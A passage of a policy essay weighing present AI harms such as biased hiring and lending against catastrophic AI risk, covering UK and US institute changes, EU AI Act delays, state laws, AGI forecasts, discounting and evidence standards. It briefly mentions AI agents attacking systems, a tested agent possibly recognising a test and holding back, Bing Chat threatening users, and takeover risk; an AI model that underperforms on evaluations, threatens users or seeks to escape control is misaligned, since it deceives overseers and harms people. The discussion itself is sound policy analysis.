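In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was dealing with those through its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that AI products are trustworthy, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The challenge was a weak substitute, because its winners had already been chosen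 the year before.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned" that the UK's AI Security Institute had dropped its focus on bias (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the agency, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, the change took little away from work on bias there.

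Kyle's letter gives some support to the idea that fear of catastrophe pushed bias out of the institute's work. He kept loss of control within its work and cited warnings that danger might come from the models themselves. But he also gave it a new team on criminal misuse and named fraud and child sexual abuse, both present harms, among its concerns. The institute's researchers later helped run the large persuasion experiments of 2026. Kyle was separating security threats from discrimination rather than future catastrophes from present harms.

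National security explains fairly well what the institute kept, but it is less clear why the government chose to announce that the institute would stop working on bias. The AI Now Institute saw the change as part of a turn towards defence. Politics probably played a part too. Three days before the renaming, US Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign the summit's declaration (Fortune, 2025). Kyle's pairing of bias with freedom of speech echoes American complaints that safety rules lead to censorship, though he didn't give that as a reason.

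### American agencies drop fairness and safety together

In 2025 the Trump administration turned against both AI safety and AI fairness. Safety should have gained if concern about it had displaced fairness in the American government. In February, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops ways of measuring and testing technology. In March, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement it asks outside partners to sign, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". By June the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

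NIST later relaunched the consortium of companies and universities that had advised the institute. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would focus on AI innovation and adoption, and that NIST considered this change necessary to carry out President Trump's AI plan. NIST also restarted one of the original consortium's groups, which works on chemical and biological security. This suggests that the administration will tolerate work on catastrophic risk if it counts as national security.

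Political opposition explains the loss of fairness better than anything to do with AI. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, the kind of discrimination Derek Mobley alleges against Workday. The order applies to a landlord using a paper form as much as to a company using a language model. Officials who object to that whole branch of law had reason to stop caring about biased software whether or not they feared superintelligence.

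### What the EU delayed and what it didn't

Laws give a more mixed picture. The table shows where the main rules on each side stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Main concern | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on social scoring and similar practices | Present harms | Apply since February 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Both | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Present harms | Delayed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
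| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery without consent | Present harms | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| California's frontier law | Catastrophic risk | Applies since January 2026 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Present harms | Applies since January 2026 |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | Present harms | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier law | Catastrophic risk | Due to apply from January 2027 |
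| Colorado's anti-discrimination law | Present harms | Repealed; a narrower law is due to apply from January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

The European Union's AI Act dealt with some present harms first. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the practices the Act has prohibited since February 2025, including detecting emotions at work and scraping the internet for faces. The Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and agents, until eighteen months later.

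That power took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), companies with the most advanced models must address risks including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, and also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Rules on labelling deepfakes and chatbots started to apply the same day.

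The rules for high-risk uses, which cover AI in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, were also due to start on 2 August, but lawmakers postponed most of them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Judging by the dates alone, it could look as if the EU had swapped its protections against bias for protections against rogue models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives other reasons in its opening recitals: late technical standards, late preparations by national governments and higher costs for companies than expected. The Commission had proposed the regulation in November 2025, months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The date for the model rules had not changed since 2024, so nobody had brought them forward to fill the gap.

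The delays in appointing national regulators were real, although lawmakers could have been using the missing standards as an excuse to please industry. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, says that in December 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the Act and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. The high-risk rules depend heavily on these national regulators, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the model rules. This helps explain why the model rules were ready first.

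The same regulation postponed the duty to test for bias but made it easier for more organisations to test voluntarily. A company can't easily check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently unless it knows who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already made a limited exception for providers of high-risk systems. The regulation extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems, where the data is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply.

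EU lawmakers also acted quickly on sexual deepfakes. The Commission's original proposal didn't mention them, but after Grok's sexualised images caused outrage early in 2026, governments and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They agreed on the final version in May, in the same deal that delayed the high-risk rules, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover.

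On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. The ban may do little until governments appoint people to enforce it. But fear of more powerful AI didn't stop politicians from acting on a present harm that angered voters. Biased credit scoring causes less outrage because few of the people it affects find out.

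### Frontier laws and civil rights laws in America

California has regulated both catastrophic risks and present harms from AI, which is evidence against simple crowding out. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed another that requires makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to add extra protections for minors. Also in October, new state rules applied California's existing ban on job discrimination to automated hiring tools.

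On the day he approved the chatbot law, he vetoed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions and limited how employers could use them. He said its notice requirements were too broad. A year earlier he had vetoed a tougher bill on frontier models, which would have required developers to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters and be able to shut their models down. One of his objections was that the bill was based on a model's size, not on whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

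This veto comes closest to showing the reverse effect in legislation, since the governor used concerns typical of AI ethics to reject a safety law. But he didn't then sign a broad law on critical decisions, so AI ethics gained little from the veto. Large technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and their lobbying may have mattered more to him than his stated reasons.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the effects of their systems every year and report any discrimination they found. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one that drops all three duties, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. Under the new law, a company must tell people when AI will materially influence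 an important decision. It must also explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and let them ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

Jones Walker, a law firm, calls Colorado's change to its AI law a retrenchment, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a refinement that shifts attention from the technology to its results. Rejected applicants get a useful explanation, and companies remain liable under the state's ordinary discrimination law. But people who care most about bias have good reason to see the change as a retreat, because an explanation to one applicant won't reveal a gap between groups, and the new law doesn't require companies to look for one.

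The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law while publicly asking legislators to revisit it, and that they failed to agree for two years before a working group found a compromise. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026. The Justice Department then asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

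Under an agreement in that case, the state's attorney general can't act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. As of late October, xAI hadn't yet had to file that request because the state was still writing the detailed rules. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general won't be able to punish those that don't at first. These accounts contain no mention of legislators giving up protection against bias in order to regulate frontier models.

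Illinois shows that a law against discriminatory AI can survive. Its employment law has been in effect since January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, which gives January 2027 as the start date for New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

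States have settled for weaker laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with duties to inform people about decisions. California passed a frontier law based mainly on disclosure after Newsom vetoed one that required precautions, and New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act before signing it. In each case companies objected to the cost of the stricter version. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, with no exemption for those on catastrophic risk. The two causes seem to share opponents more than they compete for legislators' time.

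The federal position may change. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. So far Congress has done more about present harms. In 2025 it criminalised publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, while the commitments AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 were voluntary.

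### Why the dates can't settle it

Britain's decision about bias came fifteen months after it hosted the first global summit on AI safety and three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Someone who thinks fear of catastrophe crowded out fairness can point to the summit, and someone who blames American politics can point to the speech. The dates fit both explanations equally well, and both or neither could be true, so people have to look at what the decision-makers said, what else they cut at the same time, and what they would probably have done otherwise.

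Comparing states gives weak evidence on whether one concern crowds out the other. If safety laws used up the political effort available for AI, states with frontier laws should do less about present harms, but California does more about both. However, California passes many laws on most subjects, and this general tendency to regulate could hide some crowding out. Because there are so few frontier laws anywhere, the comparison can rule out only a very large effect.

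The best example here of safety crowding out ethics is the British institute, though the government's idea of security was much of the reason. The best example of the reverse is Newsom's 2024 veto, though lobbying may have influenced it more than ethics did. In neither case is there evidence that the winning side received money or staff that would otherwise have gone to the other.

The EU's AI Office may be a better test, because its limited staff have to deal with both kinds of risk. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was hiring 38 more people as enforcement began. In late August it sent companies its first formal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about the safety and security of models, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and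 training data. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents.

Campaigners and politicians want the same officials to do different things. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, said regulators should focus on the few companies building the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In December, 81 members of the European Parliament called for investigations of companies that fail to keep out undressing apps. The office can do some of both. If it published how it divides its investigators' time, people could see the trade-off and any cases it put off.

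## Time horizons: how soon, how lasting and how much the future counts

People in AI ethics and AI safety often defend their judgments about which kinds of harm can wait by calling some harms immediate and others long-term. But "long-term" can refer to when a harm would happen, how long it would last, or how much weight to give people who live later. Extinction next year would be soon and permanent, and someone who cared nothing for future generations would still want to prevent it because it would kill her. Biased lending is happening now, but a family that can't get a mortgage today may have less to leave to its grandchildren.

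### What the forecasters are dating

Forecasts made in 2026 for very capable AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters have different milestones in mind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company will have a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning that it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They write for the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually every task.

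Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked its panellists when most of them would agree that such a system exists.

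| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis, October | AGI, as he defines it | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | AGI, as the institute defines it | Median 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
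| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | AGI, as the institute defines it | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its definitions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even the long forecast therefore includes a one-in-five chance within about thirteen years. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody chooses to slow down, so a pause would postpone the milestones without proving the forecasters wrong.

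None of these is a forecast of when a catastrophe would happen. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the time until an AI system has some capability, the time until people can no longer change course, and the time until everyone is dead. The gaps between them could be short or long. A terrorist might also use a much weaker system to make a virus before any of these milestones.

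### Why the short forecasts got shorter

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August, the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to calculate such a date. It starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

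months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives roughly May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought uplift might be as low as 1.04. The excess over 1 would then have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take about 44 months and move the date to spring 2030. If the excess doubled every ten months instead of every five, the delay would be about as long. The estimates of uplift come partly from surveys in which AI company employees judge their own productivity and may well exaggerate it.

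The group's November forecasts rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, on these figures AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of that by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive.

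In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated using several methods, which mostly pointed to 2027. But several of these methods use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

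Zvi thinks the new forecasts are moving in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In *AI #194*, he quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warns of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

The institute's panel answered before METR's report and before the summer's attacks by AI agents, so its members might give earlier dates now. Their near-term forecasts had also been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a task length of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

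In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found the same tendency more widely. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This is a reason not to dismiss the panel's later dates, because the panel's definition requires AI to do well in every kind of office job and not just on tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, concludes that none seems especially reliable. Governments therefore have to plan for a wide range of dates.

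### What a short or long forecast does to the dispute

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could take over AI research before the European Union's postponed rules on biased hiring software take effect in December 2027. Derek Mobley could still be waiting then for a ruling on whether Workday's software discriminated against him. People who expect AI to advance this quickly can't sensibly treat ethics as urgent and safety as distant, because both kinds of harm call for action now. They can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what a society owes people like Mobley and which remedies work.

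A short forecast doesn't strengthen the case for every kind of safety work. A doctoral student who begins a five-year project on controlling AI will finish too late to help with a danger that arrives in two years. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Some work on present harms still makes sense on a very short forecast. For example, an instruction can remove a racial gap from a lending model the same afternoon it is added.

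With a long forecast, present harms are again much closer in time than the risks from AGI. If AGI arrives in 2050, a child born this year could grow up, apply for jobs and be rejected by biased software before then. Safety researchers would have decades in which to study systems more like the dangerous ones. A foundation could also invest part of its safety budget, and £1 million growing at 3% a year above inflation would be worth about £2 million by 2050. Delaying spending on fairness in the same way would leave job applicants exposed to biased software in the meantime.

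But the median is a poor guide to how long safety work can wait. A director who trusts the panel's figures and does nothing about safety until 2045 accepts a roughly one-in-three chance that AGI will arrive before then.

### Harms that outlast their causes

Extinction is permanent. Discrimination and surveillance can end, but they often last much longer than the technology or policy that caused them.

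In the 1930s, an American federal agency drew maps that graded urban neighbourhoods by how risky they were for mortgage lenders, and it gave many Black neighbourhoods the lowest grade. The economists Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared areas on either side of the boundaries and found that a lower grade reduced home ownership and house values for decades. Some effects were still detectable in 2010, more than forty years after Congress banned racial discrimination in housing.

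AI can entrench unfairness in a similar way. When a lender's model wrongly rejects people, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. If it trains the next model only on the loans it made, the training data will contain no evidence of the mistake. The lender can break the cycle by approving a random sample of borderline applicants, but it has to suspect a problem first.

Surveillance also leaves lasting damage. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared East German counties where the secret police had used different numbers of informers. Decades after the regime fell, people in the more heavily monitored counties trusted others less and earned less. AI could make a surveillance state harder to overthrow, because a government can use software to monitor everyone without a huge staff of informers, any of whom might change sides.

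Some existential risk researchers count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, even though its subjects survive. If AI-assisted surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent, work against surveillance would address existential risk as well as privacy. Most surveillance systems are far less powerful than that, though. A city can remove face recognition after an election, but if someone has already copied the database, the copy could still be used to identify residents, who can't change their faces.

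Permanence alone is no reason to put one harm ahead of another. A deepfake that strangers have saved may circulate for ever, but it hurts far fewer people than a recession that ends in two years. Comparing harms requires knowing how many people they affect and how badly, as well as how long they last.

### How much future people count

Longtermists argue that people in the future matter as much as people alive today, that there could be far more of them, and that people today can affect their lives. The philosopher William MacAskill concludes that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists call it the most important one.

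The number of future people at stake could be very large. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species survives, 130 trillion people would be born. Suppose a project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, it would save 8,000 of the people alive today, and counting future people would add about 130 million lives.

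Many philosophers deny that the second figure belongs in the calculation. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create happy people. On this view, extinction wrongs the people it kills but not those who never exist, since there is nobody to miss out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit raised a problem for such views. If a country uses up its natural resources, people will meet different partners and have different children than they otherwise would have. In two centuries its citizens may be poor, but none of them can complain of being made worse off, because they would not have existed under a better policy. Most people still think the policy is wrong, so harm to particular people can't be all that matters.

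Another objection is that people may favour those closer to them. Andreas Mogensen argues that if parents may put their own children first, a generation may give its own children somewhat more weight than remote descendants. This would reduce the weight of the distant future, though not to zero. But the argument gives no reason to care less about a catastrophe that would kill one's children.

Another objection is that people know too little about the distant future to help it. Someone in the year 1000 who wanted to help the people of 2026 would have had almost no idea what to do. Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception because its effects are certain to last, so preventing it would help the distant future even if people can predict little else about it. That is a reason to prevent extinction, but people would still have to work out which projects would do so.

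David Thorstad raises a mathematical objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating all of this century's risk would raise the average only to five, because the same danger returns in the next century. The gain is one century whether the recurring risk is 20% or 1%. To get an astronomical gain, longtermists have to assume that the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Perhaps it will, if people learn to control AI and settle other planets, but then the case for longtermism depends on an optimistic forecast reaching thousands of years ahead.

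A longtermist could take either side in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. MacAskill also wants to improve the values that future societies inherit, and he counts the abolition of slavery as such an improvement. A longtermist who thinks AI could entrench today's prejudices for centuries has a strong reason to work on bias.

### Working through the discount rate

Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. If the discount rate is *r*, a harm *t* years away has the weight

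weight = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At 3% a year, a harm ten years away has a weight of 1 / 1.03¹⁰, or 74% of what it would have today.

| Years until the harm | Weight at 1% | Weight at 3% | Weight at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 51% |
| 50 | 61% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.1% |

The rate itself usually comes from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ηg* + *δ*

Here *g* is the growth rate of people's consumption and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. With growth of 2%, an *η* of 1 and a *δ* of 1%, the discount rate is 3%. The *ηg* term makes sense for money, because £100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. It doesn't apply in the same way to pain or death, since a broken leg hurts just as much in a wealthier society.

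That leaves *δ*, which combines two things. One is the chance that something prevents the benefit from arriving, such as a disaster that kills the people who would have received it. The other is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Ramsey thought pure time preference had no ethical justification, and the philosopher Toby Ord agrees. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, set *δ* at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance of extinction. At that rate, a death a century from now counts about 90% as much as a death today.

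If the danger lies within a decade, these disagreements about the discount rate matter far less than disagreements about the chance of catastrophe. Eight billion deaths in ten years' time would count as about 6 billion at 3% a year, and about 4 billion at 7%. Two of the forecasts that Carissa Véliz cites differ by a factor of 80, though they are for somewhat different outcomes.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the longtermist argument. At 3%, 130 million births a year for ever count as only 130 million ÷ 0.03, or about 4.3 billion people, so all future generations together would weigh less than the people alive now. Discounting also makes permanence matter less. A harm that recurs every year for ever counts as about 33 years' worth, while one that stops after fifty years counts as about 26. Someone who discounts lives at 3% should therefore reject longtermism and see little difference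 between permanent discrimination and discrimination that lasts half a century. They can still be very worried about AI in the 2030s.

### Planning for what nobody can foresee

Another objection to looking far ahead is practical. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further into the future, which makes it impractical to plan around them. If a plan works only when ten independent assumptions are all true, and each has a 90% chance, the plan has a 35% chance of working. With twenty, the chance falls to 12%.

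Richards and colleagues also expect warnings. AI systems depend on people to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. An AI system could survive without people only after someone had automated all of this work, and people would be able to see each step and intervene. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger that governments spend relatively little on because it is so improbable.

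But governments haven't waited to find an asteroid heading for Earth before preparing for one. NASA has spent decades cataloguing large asteroids, and in 2022, as a test, it changed the orbit of a small, harmless one by crashing a spacecraft into it. It did both without knowing which asteroid might threaten Earth, or when. Multiplying unknowns weaken detailed plans more than general ones, which is another reason for people who look far ahead to favour general resilience.

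Some preparation also takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six years before its postponed rules on high-risk uses are due to apply. A checkpoint helps only if people have enough time to respond between the warning and the danger. If a law takes six years and the warning comes two years before the danger, legislators have to start four years before the warning.

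Not everyone will see the warning, either. Outsiders would notice fully automated mines and power stations, but Anthropic hadn't released its fastest models, and METR couldn't publish most of what it found most informative. Richards and colleagues' checkpoints are a good reason to doubt that AI could replace humanity suddenly. They offer less protection against an AI system that helps someone make a virus, because that wouldn't require an automated economy.

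### If the forecast is wrong

Some people put present harms first because they think catastrophe is distant, and they would have to reconsider if it turned out to be near. Others rely on a baseline duty to people such as job applicants or deepfake victims, which doesn't depend on the date. A lender, for example, has the same obligation to treat people fairly whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080. The date might still affect which work gets additional funding.

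Some people put catastrophic risks first because they think disaster is imminent. If it is really forty years away, they should give up emergency measures and favour slower research. They may still rank catastrophe first because of its size, if they don't discount future lives much.

Preparing too late for a catastrophe could be fatal, while preparing too early usually wastes money. But that favours early preparation only when its downsides are fairly small. Improving computer security protects people even if no catastrophe occurs, whereas a ten-year halt to AI development might delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. And if discrimination is neglected for a decade while people prepare for a catastrophe that never happens, those who suffer it don't get those years back.

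Zvi recommends plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He also warns that critics will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the forecasters were wrong. It would be evidence against them, but not proof. For example, imagine that you find two forecasters equally credible, and one gives a 50% chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2027 while the other gives 5%. If the year passes without one, your confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 34%. But a campaigner who promises the public a catastrophe by a particular date will be proved wrong if it doesn't happen by then.

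## What counts as evidence: recorded harms and forecast ones

People who put present harms first can usually point to a record, such as an audit, a court file or a faked photograph of a real pupil. People who put catastrophic risks first have no record of the event they fear most, because nobody would survive an extinction to write one. They rely instead on tests of what AI systems can do, near misses, experts' estimates and theoretical arguments. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the evidence shows and how much of it a government needs before it acts.

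### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | That a system treats similar people differently, and by how much | How many real people the system has harmed |
| Court finding | That a company is legally responsible for harming particular people | How common such harm is |
| Incident record | That a kind of harm happens | How often it happens |
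| Capability test | That a system can do something dangerous in test conditions | Whether it would do so in ordinary use |
| Near miss | That safeguards can fail in a particular way | How likely a full disaster is |
| Expert probability | What informed people believe | Whether they are right |
| Theoretical argument | Which assumptions lead to catastrophe | Whether those assumptions hold |

Evidence of present harms also has gaps. The Character.AI settlement, for example, left open whether a chatbot had caused a death. An auditor who sends invented applications to a hiring model has to assume that the model treats real applicants the same way. Similarly, a tester who watches an agent break into a practice computer has to assume that the agent could break into a bank's.

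Capability tests provide stronger evidence when an agent succeeds at a dangerous task than when it fails. An agent that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may have recognised the test and held back, or the testers may not have found the instructions that bring out its full ability.

Records of past harm are a poor guide to events that have never happened. As the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, counting deaths from AI so far would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, but the count would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says those successes led engineers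 to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely.

### How much evidence should policy need?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" AI policies to address it. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard would make governments systematically neglect certain harms.

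One of their reasons is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but they may miss the subtler associations it makes. Western researchers who study fairness mostly look at race and gender, so they may overlook discrimination by caste in India.

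Those examples of bias are all present harms, so a demand for more evidence can hurt AI ethics as much as AI safety. Casper and colleagues quote members of Congress who opposed California's 2024 safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser who made much the same argument against rules on AI discrimination, calling them "a solution in search of a problem". Waiting for recorded harms favours people affected by harms that are easy to document, such as deepfakes, over a job applicant who never learns why she was rejected and people worried about a catastrophe.

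Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 proposal had undisclosed ties to AI companies. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

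Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In early 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments.

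Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in July 2025 and recommended many of the same measures, including testing before release, monitoring of harms afterwards, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. They acknowledged the tobacco industry's tactics, and several declared their company ties. They also suggested that people who disagree about a danger could agree in advance on what to do if particular evidence appears.

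The two groups now differ mainly over burdensome restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues want evidence of marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This test is sensible for present harms too, as the comparison of lending models with human lenders showed.

### When a precaution pays for itself

A government can justify a precaution without showing that a disaster is likely. Suppose the precaution costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 200, and the precaution always works. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the government avoids an average loss of 200 × *p* by spending 1. Acting therefore pays if

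*p* > 1 / 200 = 0.5%

If the precaution works only half the time, it avoids half as much, so acting pays if

*p* > 1 / (0.5 × 200) = 1%

A government would be wrong to demand proof before spending anything here, because even a 2% chance of disaster justifies the cost. But people can offer such estimates without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't spend much on preparing for an alien invasion. If officials accepted every estimate, any sufficiently frightening story would qualify for funding.

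A precaution that passes this test still isn't necessarily the best use of additional resources, since spending them on correcting biased software might prevent a larger loss.

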